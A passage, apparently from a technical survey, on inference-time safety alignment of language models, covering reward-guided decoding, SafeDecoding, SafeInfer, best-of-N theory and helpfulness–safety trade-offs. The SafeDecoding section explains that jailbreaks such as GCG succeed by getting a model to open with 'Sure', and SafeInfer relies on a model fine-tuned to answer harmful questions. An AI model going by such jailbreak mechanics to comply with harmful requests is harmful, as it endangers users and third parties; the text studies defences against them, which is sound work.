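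Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on LLaMA-7B, an early open model, with prompts from a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, the average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding. They used the same reward model to steer and grade the responses, so this figure mostly shows that the search works. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 rated the ARGS response as better or tied 64.33% of the time, which suggests that the scores for unfinished text carried some information. Raising w helped only up to a point, after which even the average reward fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours tokens with an immediate reward at the expense of the whole response.

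*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) still uses ARGS as a baseline, with k = 25 and a weight of 0.5 or 1, depending on the benchmark.

### Training on unfinished responses

Rashid and colleagues' own remedy is to train the reward model on unfinished text. They cut both responses in a preference pair after the same number of tokens, i, and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the openings:

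−log σ( r(x, y_w^(1:i)) − r(x, y_l^(1:i)) )

They repeat this for a random sample of lengths. Decoding then works much as in ARGS, so they call the method PARGS (Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling).

The labels are the weak point, because annotators compared only complete responses, while the training assumes that the opening of a better response is itself better. A harmful answer may start with ten harmless tokens, which still count as part of the losing response. With enough data, this noise averages out, and Rashid and colleagues prove that the difference between two scores then gives the probability that a response with the first opening beats a response with the second. But this probability applies to responses in the preference dataset, which may continue an opening quite differently from how the frozen model would.

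The experiments favoured PARGS over ARGS, though not always clearly. In summarising Reddit posts with GPT2-large, PARGS averaged 2.36 on a separate reward model and ARGS 1.57, with standard errors of about 0.2. In dialogue, the scores were −0.88 and −0.97, a difference well within the margin of error. In English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered the average quality score from 31.7 to 29.4, while the greedy version of PARGS raised it to 33.2. The margins of error were over 3 points, but the direction fits the theory that unsuitable scores for unfinished text can do harm.

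### Predicting how the response will end

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a scorer to predict the final reward. Their prefix value function is the average reward of the complete response if the frozen model writes the rest:

V(x, y_≤t) = E[ r(x, y) ], with the remaining tokens drawn from π_ref

They use V as the score s in the reweighting formula. If the scores in the car-theft table are values of this kind, the text "Car thieves often" has a value of 0.6 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = −0.3. Steering this one token with w = 1 raises the expected reward to about 0.52.

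CD-FUDGE is one of two ways to train the value function. The frozen model generates many complete responses, a reward model scores them, and the value function learns to predict the final score from the partial response at every point. The same opening can lead to responses with different scores, so the prediction that minimises the squared error is their average score.

CD-Q works out values backwards from the end of a response. A complete response's value is its reward, and the value of any unfinished text should equal the average value one token later, weighted by the frozen model's probabilities, as in the calculation that gave −0.3. Training reduces the gap between the value predicted for the unfinished text and this average. CD-Q can learn from existing responses, but it still needs the frozen model's probabilities for each next token.

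Mudgal and colleagues prove that their formula is optimal for an objective that trades off, at each token, the expected reward against the KL divergence from the frozen model. Its results can differ from those of the exact sum over continuations. Suppose one token leads to a final reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability, and another always leads to a reward of 2. Both have a value of 2, so with w = 1 controlled decoding multiplies both probabilities by e² ≈ 7.4. The exact formula multiplies the first by (e⁰ + e⁴)/2 ≈ 27.8, because later steering can make the better ending more likely. The value function averages rewards over unsteered continuations, so controlled decoding gives less weight than the exact formula to tokens that could lead either way.

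A prefix scorer also allows a compromise with best-of-N, called blockwise selection. It draws K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one the scorer rates highest and continues from there. Mudgal and colleagues matched the reward of ordinary best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples. Blockwise selection can move further from the frozen model, because the bound on KL divergence applies to each block separately. With four candidates per block, the bound is 0.64 for one block and 5.1 for eight.

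Chittepu and colleagues compared ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q on a Llama model with three billion parameters. CD-Q was the most harmless according to separate reward and cost models, and the strongest overall according to GPT-4o-mini. They attribute these results to how CD-Q scores unfinished text. The explanation is plausible, but they used their own implementation of CD-Q because no public code existed. According to the reward model, all three methods also made responses less helpful than the unsteered model's, so better scoring of unfinished text did not remove the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness.

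### Using a language model as the reward model

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, give the reward model a different form. Their scorer is itself a language model, π_r, and the reward of a response is the logarithm of the probability that π_r gives it:

r(x, y) = log π_r(y₁ | x) + log π_r(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π_r(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

They train this autoregressive reward model on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward is a sum over tokens, so it supplies a score for each next token directly:

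π(v | x, y_<t) ∝ π_ref(v | x, y_<t) × π_r(v | x, y_<t)^(1/β)

Suppose π_r assigns probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% to "use", "target" and "get". With β = 1, multiplying these by the frozen model's probabilities and rescaling gives 22%, 67% and 11%. A smaller β would give π_r more weight. ARGS has to score each candidate token separately, whereas π_r scores the whole vocabulary at once.

Xu and colleagues prove that every reward can be required to be the logarithm of a probability without loss of generality. For any reward function r, dividing exp(r) by its sum over all possible responses gives a probability distribution. The logarithm of that probability differs from the original reward by the same amount for every response to a prompt, and this shift changes neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the best policy under a KL penalty.

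This form also avoids the arbitrary scores that Rashid and colleagues warn about, at least in the ideal case. The right probabilities for all complete responses determine the probability of every token in them. In one of the paper's examples, a scorer trained for harmlessness gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel".

GenARM is still an approximation. The proof is about the rewards of complete responses, but the decoding formula multiplies and rescales probabilities one token at a time, which again leaves out the sum over continuations.

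The scorer can be much smaller than the model it guides. Xu and colleagues used a scorer with seven billion parameters to steer a frozen model with 70 billion, and report that their method, GenARM, clearly outperformed earlier methods of guided decoding. Developers can also multiply in several scorers with different weights. *UniARM* (2026) builds on this approach to serve several objectives at once.

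### Mixing in a safety expert

A second model can also influence the text without acting as a reward model. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that when a jailbreak succeeded on Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023, "Sure" was by far the most likely first token, but openings such as "Sorry" were still among the most likely alternatives. The model could still refuse, so the developer only needed to make refusal more likely.

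To do this, they fine-tune a copy of the model as a safety expert. They collect 36 harmful requests from 18 categories, have the original model answer them, and use GPT-4 to keep only the refusals. Then they train the copy on these refusals with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

During decoding, both models compute their next-token probabilities. The software goes down the two ranked lists until they have at least five tokens in common, and it considers only the shared tokens. For each of these, it computes

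P(v) = p(v) + α · ( p_expert(v) − p(v) )

and rescales the results. With α = 0 this is the original model, and with α = 1 it is the expert. The researchers use α = 3, which goes well beyond the expert. If the original model gives "Sure" 70% and "Sorry" 10%, and the expert gives them 10% and 80%, the formula gives −1.1 for "Sure" and 2.2 for "Sorry". A negative number can't be a probability, but greedy decoding, which the main experiments used, simply takes the highest value. On a harmless request, the two models should mostly agree, so the difference between them is small and the original probabilities hardly change.

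SafeDecoding steers only the first two tokens, and the original model writes the rest alone. Many jailbreaks work by getting a model to start with an agreeable phrase, because the opening strongly influences what follows. Steering every token would also be slower and could make the model too cautious.

On Vicuna, SafeDecoding cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for an effective suffix, from 100% to 4%, and that of another attack, DeepInception, from 100% to zero. These figures overstate the method's effect, because the test counted any response containing a standard refusal phrase as a failed attack, and SafeDecoding makes such phrases more likely at the start of a response. The researchers found that 31 of 250 responses began with a refusal and then complied. GPT-4's ratings of harm, on a scale from 1 to 5, are better evidence. They fell from 4.70 to 1.12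 for GCG and from 3.62 to 1.08 for DeepInception. On MT-Bench, a general test with a maximum score of 10, Vicuna's score fell only from 6.70 to 6.63, and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07.

### Shifting hidden states

Steering can also happen earlier, before the network has computed any token probabilities. A simple way to find a direction for this is to run the model on safe and unsafe examples, record the hidden states at one layer, and subtract the averages:

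d = average hidden state on safe examples − average hidden state on unsafe examples

During generation, the software replaces the hidden state h at one layer with h + γ·d, where d is a fixed direction and γ sets the strength of the shift. The later layers then compute the next-token probabilities from the shifted state. This avoids running a scorer, but the same direction has to work for every request.

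Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) combine a shift of this kind with guided decoding in *SafeInfer*. They derive the direction from safe examples alone, without subtracting an average over unsafe ones. They write prompts that contain several harmful questions with safe answers, followed by one more question. They identify the attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens) that most influence the model's behaviour, average each head's output over the prompts, and sum the averages. They add this sum, called the "safety amplification vector", to the hidden state at one layer.

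The decoding step uses a second model that they have deliberately fine-tuned to answer harmful questions. For each token, the software takes the higher of the two probabilities, one from the shifted model and one from the harmful model, and rescales these maxima into a distribution C. It then subtracts a multiple of C from the shifted model's probabilities:

P(v) = p_shifted(v) − η · C(v)

Suppose the shifted model gives "Sure" 50%, "Sorry" 40% and a third token 10%, while the harmful model gives them 90%, 2% and 8%. The larger of the two probabilities for each token is 90%, 40% and 10%, and rescaling these to sum to 100% gives 64%, 29% and 7%. With η = 0.5, half of each rescaled value is subtracted from the shifted model's probability. After the results are rescaled, "Sure" has fallen to 36% and "Sorry" has risen to 51%. Tokens that the harmful model strongly favours lose the most.

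The researchers tested each step separately on the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which had already undergone safety training. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses to direct requests from six sets of harmful questions.

| Question set | No steering | Hidden-state shift only | Guided decoding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 12.50 | 4.00 | 5.50 | 3.00 |
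| AdvBench | 20.00 | 14.62 | 1.92 | 2.69 |
| HEx-PHI | 49.09 | 23.64 | 5.45 | 3.64 |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.55 | 19.92 | 2.34 | 1.94 |
| TechHazardQA | 43.00 | 45.57 | 8.85 | 6.14 |
| HarmEval | 21.63 | 14.55 | 1.82 | 1.09 |

Most of the safety improvement came from guided decoding. The hidden-state shift alone did better than guided decoding only on DangerousQA, and it made the model slightly more harmful on TechHazardQA. Adding the shift to guided decoding improved safety slightly further on five of the six datasets. These results give little support for relying on this shift alone, though steering with other directions or layers might work better.

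A stronger shift is not necessarily safer. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025), a thesis by SafeInfer's lead author, reports that harmful responses and unnecessary refusals were both lowest when γ was about 0.5. Moving further along the direction increased both.

### What still has to be trained

Only the model that writes the text is frozen, and it may be fine-tuned first. Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred responses in their dataset before freezing it, then trained the reward model from that fine-tuned version. Best-of-N needs the same kind of reward model, and also a cost model if it is to weigh harm separately. Both models reflect the annotators' disagreements and mistakes, as they do in Safe RLHF.

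Some of these components also depend on the model they steer. A value function predicts how a particular frozen model would finish a response, so Rashid and colleagues argue that developers must retrain it for each new base model. Mudgal and colleagues found that their value function still helped with a model not used in its training. Both can be right if the models finish responses in similar ways, but a developer who replaces the base model would need to check that they do. A reward model trained on preference pairs is easier to reuse because its training doesn't involve the frozen model's continuations.

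SafeDecoding and SafeInfer each fine-tune a second language model. SafeDecoding's second model, called the expert, needs only a few dozen refusals as training data, and the original model still writes nearly all of the response. SafeInfer's second model readily answers harmful questions, so its developers would have to keep it secure.

ProSocialAlign, the later test-time method by Banerjee and colleagues, changes the base model's weights without training that model further. They fine-tune a copy on harmful questions and answers, subtract the original weights from the copy's, and keep only the largest differences. They then subtract a multiple of this "harm vector" from the base model's weights, and a reward model of the GenARM type guides the altered model as it writes. Turning off the guidance would leave the weight changes in place, so a developer who wanted the original behaviour back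 would also have to restore the old weights.

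## Do both strategies aim at the same result?

In theory, they do. For a given reference model, pair of scorers, KL penalty and safety budget, a short formula describes the single best policy. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to approximate that policy, while best-of-N and token-level guidance approximate it at run time. None of these methods matches it exactly, and the gap matters most when the reference model rarely writes a safe answer.

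### The formula for the best policy

Take a fixed multiplier λ. For each prompt, the problem is to find the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The solution multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its combined score, r − λc:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( ( r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y) ) / β ) / Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one response scores β points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e, about 2.7.

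Chittepu and colleagues prove this by rearranging the formula. Taking logarithms gives r − λc = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. With this in place of r − λc, the quantity to be maximised becomes, for any policy π,

β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is β log Z(x), and only π* reaches it.

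Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that if a policy stays at least as close to the reference model as π* does, and its average score is within ε of the best possible, then its KL divergence from π* is at most ε/β. So if fine-tuning and steering both came very close to the optimum, they would produce the same texts with nearly the same frequencies.

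That leaves the choice of λ. Chittepu and colleagues call their method for this Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA). They average the maximum over prompts and add λτ, which gives the dual function:

g(λ) = β · E_x[ log Z(x) ] + λτ

Huang and colleagues minimise this function before their single training run, but with a margin over the reference model instead of a budget τ. For any λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is at least as high as the value of any policy whose average cost is at most τ. Its minimum equals the highest value these policies can achieve if some policy has an average cost strictly below τ.

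The slope of g is easy to interpret:

g′(λ) = τ − ( average cost under π* )

As in Safe RLHF, λ should rise when π* is over budget and fall when it is under. The second derivative of g is the variance of the cost under π*, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance can't be negative, so g is convex and the average cost never increases as λ rises. A binary search will therefore find the right λ by trying the midpoint of an interval, checking whether the average cost is above or below τ, and keeping the half that contains the answer. If π* meets the budget when λ = 0, the limit has no effect and the search isn't needed.

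The result also works as a price. Loosening the budget by a small amount δ raises the best achievable value by about λδ.

### Three answers worked through

Suppose the reference model can give only three answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Cost | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 − 2λ |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | −1 | 1 + λ |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | −2 | −1 + 2λ |

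Let β = 1 and τ = 0. The reference model's average cost is 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.3, which is over budget. The right multiplier makes the average cost zero:

2 × 0.5e^(2 − 2λ) − 1 × 0.3e^(1 + λ) − 2 × 0.2e^(−1 + 2λ) = 0

The search starts with the interval from 0 to 1.

| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.806 | 0.178 | 0.016 | 1.40 |
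| 1 | 0.153 | 0.680 | 0.167 | −0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.468 | 0.463 | 0.069 | 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.286 | 0.599 | 0.114 | −0.26 |
| 0.625 | 0.373 | 0.537 | 0.090 | 0.03 |
| 0.637 (after more steps) | 0.364 | 0.543 | 0.093 | 0.00 |

At λ = 0.637 the three numerators are 0.5e^0.726 = 1.033, 0.3e^1.637 = 1.542 and 0.2e^0.274 = 0.263, which add up to 2.838. Dividing each by this total gives the probabilities in the last row.

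Comparing the policy's value with the dual function shows that no policy within the budget can do better. The policy's average reward is 2 × 0.364 + 0.543 − 0.093 = 1.179, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.136, so its value is 1.179 − 0.136 = 1.043. Because τ is zero, the dual function g(λ) equals ln 2.838, which is also 1.043.

The reward alone would have raised the probability of the harmful answer, A, to 81%. The limit keeps it to 36%. A can still be this likely because the limit applies to the average across answers, and B and C offset A.

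### Estimating the multiplier from samples

A real model has far too many possible responses to list, so Chittepu and colleagues estimate the averages from samples:

1. Draw 20 responses from the frozen model for each of 2,000 prompts and score them for reward and cost.
2. For a trial value of λ, weight each response by exp((r − λc)/β), and compute the weighted average cost for each prompt and then across prompts.
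3. Raise or lower λ by binary search until that average meets the budget.
4. Pass r − λc to the decoder as its score.

In case users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts, they repeat the search on 10,000 random resamplings of the data and keep the 97.5th percentile of the results. This takes about two minutes once the responses and scores exist.

They also prove that the estimate approaches the right λ as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. But their error bound is too loose to be much use with 20 responses. For scores between −1 and 1, with β = 1 and a search up to λ = 1, the part of the bound that accounts for having few responses allows an error of about 346 in the average cost, which can never exceed 1. A better guide is Huang and colleagues' finding that λ comes out too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, which makes a model more cautious than the budget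 requires.

### What fine-tuning approximates

Safe RLHF aims at a policy of the same form, but with a different β. Dai and colleagues split the KL penalty between reward and cost, so the optimum for a fixed λ is π* with β replaced by β(1 + λ)/2. The Beaver models used β = 0.1, so the effective value is 0.1 when λ is 1 and 0.2 when λ is 3. Raising λ, the weight on harm, therefore also increases the penalty for moving away from the starting model, relative to the combined score. Using the same λ in LARA and Safe RLHF would generally produce different policies.

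Two other features move the result away from the formula. Dai and colleagues keep training on the supervised examples alongside the reinforcement learning, which pulls the model back towards imitation. They also replace the reference model after each round. If all three rounds reached their optimum with the same scorers, λ and β, the final policy would be

π_ref(y | x) × exp( 3 · ( r − λc ) / β ′ ), rescaled to add up to 1

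where π_ref is the original Alpaca model and β ′ is the effective penalty. That is the same as a single round with a penalty one-third as strong. In practice the scorers changed too, so Beaver-v3 approximates a considerably more aggressive policy than one round of the same training would.

Training is not guaranteed to reach any of these targets. Du and colleagues point out that the constrained problem can be non-convex when a fixed set of weights has to produce the probabilities, so training may settle on an inferior solution.

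### How closely best-of-N matches

Best-of-N takes no account of how much better one response is than another. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* gives its exact distribution, assuming that no two responses have the same score:

π_N(y | x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

F(y) is the probability that one draw from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. Both depend only on how responses rank by score, whereas π* depends on the size of every difference in score.

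In the three-answer example, the ranking is B, A, C for any λ between 0.33 and 0.75. Best-of-N behaves the same across that range, so for this prompt λ = 0.4 works as well as a carefully tuned 0.637. The table compares several policies, all scored with λ = 0.637.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average cost | KL from reference | Average combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.91 |
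| π* with β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 1.18 |
| Best-of-3 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.32 |
| π* with β = 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.29 | 0.36 | 1.34 |
| Best-of-20 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000 | −1.00 | 1.20 | 1.64 |

Best-of-3 happens to meet the budget almost exactly, but it moves further from the reference model than π* with β = 1 does. It is fairer to compare it with π* at β = 0.59, which has the same KL divergence. The probabilities differ noticeably, but the average scores are 1.32 and 1.34. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* reports the same pattern for another three-outcome model, where the two sets of policies could differ greatly but had very similar trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence.

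With 20 draws, the model nearly always gives answer B, and the average cost is one point below the budget. Chittepu and colleagues say the calibrated λ corresponds to the constrained optimum for best-of-N, but their theorem is about π*. For best-of-N, it only suggests a sensible score. The average cost over many prompts, each with its own ranking, should respond more smoothly to λ than it does in this example.

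The two policies can match exactly, but only with unusual scores. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that the scores must have an upper limit and that their distance below it must follow an exponential distribution with the right rate. A finite list of responses can't meet these conditions, although in the paper's discrete example the gap between the policies shrinks with the inverse square of the number of possible outputs.

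Yang and colleagues showed that best-of-N approaches the optimum as responses get longer, under the unrealistic assumptions that tokens are independent and that each adds its own amount to the reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to models in which each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier text. But the number of draws has to grow exponentially with length. Allowing a KL divergence of 0.1 per token over 100 tokens would require e^10, or about 22,000, draws. They also prove only that the gap per token vanishes, so the total difference between the policies may remain.

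A small change brings best-of-N closer to π*. The software can pick one of the N responses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/β), instead of always returning the highest-scoring one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence from π* to this policy shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With 20 draws and scores between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.014 for β = 1 but about 275 for β = 0.1, which is too large to guarantee a close match. Random selection therefore matches π* well when the steering is mild, but stronger steering, meaning a smaller β, needs many more draws.

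### Why token-level guidance is a heuristic

The formula for π* applies to complete responses. Its exact token-by-token version requires a sum over every possible ending, which guided decoders approximate or leave out. Balasundaram and Rameshwar find that this kind of look-ahead factor is needed even when the model has limited memory and rewards add up along the text.

LARA can supply r − λc to any of these decoders, but it doesn't guarantee that the result will meet the budget. The calibration computes the average cost that π* would have, and a guided model that samples from a different distribution may have a higher or lower average cost. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this and call λ a "principled" heuristic in this setting. They argue that token-level methods already rely on the same approximation and that LARA adds no further one. That is fair, but a developer who must meet a particular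 budget would have to measure the guided model's average cost directly.

### What the reference model can't supply

Chittepu and colleagues varied the budget for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and measured the average cost of best-of-20 with the calibrated multiplier.

| Budget τ | Multiplier λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
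| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

Selecting for reward alone gave an average cost of −3.503, so the two loosest budgets needed no penalty. Best-of-20 met every budget down to −4.5, usually by a margin of about 0.13, which may be because the percentile was chosen cautiously. This is good evidence that the calibration works in practice despite the mismatch between best-of-N and π*.

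The multiplier λ then rises steeply. One unit of cost counts for about 0.6 units of reward at a budget of −4 and more than 17 at −4.5. At that weight, the software is practically choosing the least harmful of the 20 responses, whatever its reward. Raising λ further can barely change the choice, so the software cannot meet a budget of −5.

The three-answer example has a similar floor. With a very large λ, π* puts nearly all its probability on C, and its average cost approaches −2. Best-of-3 can return C only if C is among the three samples, which happens 49% of the time, so its average cost can't go below −1.11. Likewise, the lack of a solution at −5 applies only to the 20 samples, and Llama-3.2-3B may be able to write safer responses that are too rare to appear among them.

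Best-of-N can raise the probability of a response by at most a factor of N, because it can only return a response that is among its N draws. Suppose the reference model writes a safe and useful answer to some request once in 10,000 attempts. Twenty draws include that answer 0.2% of the time, and even 10,000 draws include it only 63% of the time. But with an effective β of 0.1, π* would give the answer a probability of 50% if the answer's combined score were 0.92 points above the alternatives, since 0.1 × ln 10,000 ≈ 0.92.

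A better way to choose among the 20 wouldn't help. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that best-of-N can be suboptimal and offers a better selection method, but any such method depends on coverage, which is how much probability the reference model gives to good responses. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a theorem by Block and Polyanskiy that sets a minimum number of draws for any method that only samples from the reference model. For the rare answer, the theorem implies that any such method must misplace at least 0.498 of the target's probability with 20 draws.

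Fine-tuning can get past this limit because it changes the model it samples from. Safe RLHF drew only two responses per prompt at a time, but it drew them from the latest version of the model. If the odds of the rare answer doubled with each set of updates, its probability would rise from 0.01% to about 9% after ten doublings and 45% after thirteen. As the answer becomes more common, it appears in more batches, which gives training more chances to reinforce it.

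Fine-tuning still needs some way to start producing the rare answer. Because the model uses the same weights for every request, learning to deflect one dangerous request usefully may make it more likely to do the same with similar ones. Training can also build on partly safe responses, with each update making slightly better ones more likely. In direct alignment, the preference pairs can also include responses that a person or a different model wrote. If none of this happens, fine-tuning will miss the rare answer as well.

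Token-level guidance isn't bound by the factor of N either, because it works directly with the next-token probabilities. A scorer that strongly favours an unlikely opening can immediately make it the most likely one. In practice, the shortlist of candidate tokens limits what guidance can do. Chittepu and colleagues considered only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, so their guided models could not write a response that needed a token outside that list.

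Reaching rare responses is a drawback when the scorers are imperfect. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show that the gap between optimising the true reward and optimising a flawed substitute grows as the substitute's errors get larger and the KL penalty gets weaker. Fine-tuning can make a rare response common even when the scorer has misjudged it, whereas best-of-20 can make it at most 20 times as likely.

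## Where are helpfulness and safety reduced to a single number?

Both strategies must eventually combine helpfulness and safety into one number, because a training update moves the weights in a single direction and a decoder needs a single probability for each candidate token. Banerjee and colleagues are right that decoding-time methods reduce several objectives to one, but Safe RLHF does too. The methods differ in how early they combine the two judgements and in what determines the relative weight of each.

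### From annotation to evaluation

Helpfulness and safety can be merged before any training, when an annotator gives a single overall verdict on two responses. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, point out that such labels can contradict each other even when annotators agree on which response is more helpful and which is safer. A reward model trained on these labels brings the same problem into fine-tuning or guided decoding.

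Dai and colleagues had annotators give one overall preference for each pair of responses from the first round, then used these preferences to train the model with ordinary PPO. The model became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because ordinary PPO also had no safety limit.

Safe RLHF keeps the labels and scorers for helpfulness and safety separate until the training update, where PPO uses λ to combine its reward and cost estimates into one. The same rule appears in *The Lagrange Algorithms*, the documentation for OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, so it is not specific to language models. Unlike in an ordinary weighted sum, the safety budget determines λ. If λ were fixed, Safe RLHF would be the fixed-weight method that Dai and colleagues compared it with.

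Safe RLHF's cost model also reduces all 14 categories of harm to a single score. A limit on that score lets a model offset more harm in one category with less in another. To limit one category separately, a developer would need another cost model and another multiplier, much as Zhang and colleagues used two limits for harmlessness and humour.

In OpenAI's safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues score each response for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both between 0 and 1, and use h × s as the reward. A severe violation has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. Borderline violations get intermediate values of s, so greater helpfulness can still make up for some loss of safety. For example, a fully helpful response with s = 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5, more than a perfectly safe one with h = 0.4.

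Some decoding methods merge the judgements of helpfulness and safety later than any of these. LARA gives the decoder a single number, r − λc, but keeps the two scorers separate, so a developer can change λ between responses. Safe RLHF fixes the final trade-off in the model's weights during training. Contrary to the usual criticism of decoding methods, those with two scorers therefore keep the judgements separate for longer than Safe RLHF does.

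Hidden-state steering is much less adjustable, because it has only one direction and one strength, γ. If the safe examples are mostly refusals, the direction represents refusal as well as safety, and changing γ cannot separate the two.

| Method | Where helpfulness and safety merge | What sets the exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with one verdict per pair | Annotation | Each annotator, privately |
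| SafeDPO | The order of each preference pair | No exchange: safe always beats harmful |
| Safe-completions | The training reward | Multiplication of the two scores |
| Safe RLHF | Each training update | The safety budget, through λ |
| LARA | The decoding score | The safety budget, through λ |
| GenARM with several scorers | Next-token probabilities | Weights chosen at run time |
| Hidden-state shift | The steering direction | The examples and γ |

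ProSocialAlign belongs with GenARM here. It handles five attributes, but its reward model combines them into one probability for each token.

Evaluation can score helpfulness and safety separately even when training combined them, although a judge asked for one overall verdict combines them again. Yuan and colleagues marked each response as safe or unsafe and rated helpfulness from 1 to 4, averaging the ratings over safe responses only. A dangerous answer therefore gets no credit for being useful, but excluding it can raise the average. Suppose a model answers ten prompts safely and scores 4 on nine of them and 2 on the hardest. Its average is 3.8. If it had answered the hardest prompt unsafely, its average would have been 4. The helpfulness average therefore means little without the safety rate.

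### What a weighted sum can miss

Banerjee and colleagues also argue that a weighted sum can find only the convex part of the Pareto frontier, where the frontier bulges outwards. The frontier consists of the points we get by plotting the average helpfulness and safety of every Pareto-optimal policy. *ParetoHqD* (2025), a paper on aligning language models with several objectives, similarly argues that if the whole frontier curves inwards, only its two ends can maximise a weighted sum.

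To see this in the car-theft example, suppose the model cannot write the good partial answer, and its only option between full compliance and refusal is a vague warning with a reward of 0 and a cost of −0.5.

| Answer | Reward | Cost | r − λc at λ = 0.3 | at λ = 0.5 | at λ = 0.6 | at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 3 | 4 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Vague warning | 0 | −0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
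| Refusal | −1 | −3 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.40 |

The vague warning is Pareto-optimal among these three responses, since full compliance is more harmful and refusal is less helpful. But it never has the highest score. Full compliance scores highest when λ is below 4/7 (about 0.57), and refusal scores highest when λ is above it. The original partial answer, with a reward of 2 and a cost of −1, scored highest over a wide range of λ because its reward was above the straight line between full compliance and refusal at the same cost.

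Other ways of producing a single number don't share this weakness of weighted sums. Chebyshev scalarisation compares each answer with the best available value on each objective and picks the answer whose largest shortfall is smallest. Here the best reward is 3 and the best cost is −3. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 7 for full compliance, 4 for refusal and 3 for the vague warning, so the method picks the vague warning. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) notes that this method can find solutions anywhere on the frontier.

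Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores, as OpenAI does, can also select some answers that no weighted sum would pick. For example, if three answers score 1, 0.4 and 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.2, 0.6 and 1 for safety, no weighted sum picks the second answer, but multiplication does, because its scores multiply to 0.24, against 0.20 for the first and 0.10 for the third.

### Why the objection is weaker for language models

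A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If it complied fully 36% of the time and refused otherwise, its average cost would be −0.5, the same as the vague warning's, but its average reward would be 0.43 instead of 0. So if only averages matter, the vague warning is no longer Pareto-optimal, and nothing is lost when the weighted sum doesn't select it.

This holds generally, because average reward and average cost are both linear in the policy's probabilities. Mixing two policies gives averages on the straight line between theirs, so the frontier cannot curve inward. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concluded that a developer needs the full set of Pareto-optimal policies only when the policies must be deterministic and the scoring rule is not linear. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues prove that weighted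 sums with positive weights find every Pareto-optimal policy and no others if policies can be random, but may miss some if policies must be deterministic.

This argument still holds with the KL penalty, because a mixture of two policies is never further from the reference model than the average of their two distances. Chittepu and colleagues rely on this property for strong duality, which means that the dual function's minimum equals the best value achievable within the budget. For an idealised policy, setting a budget therefore selects the same point on the frontier as choosing a suitable λ, so Safe RLHF's constraint cannot reach a trade-off that a weighted sum would miss.

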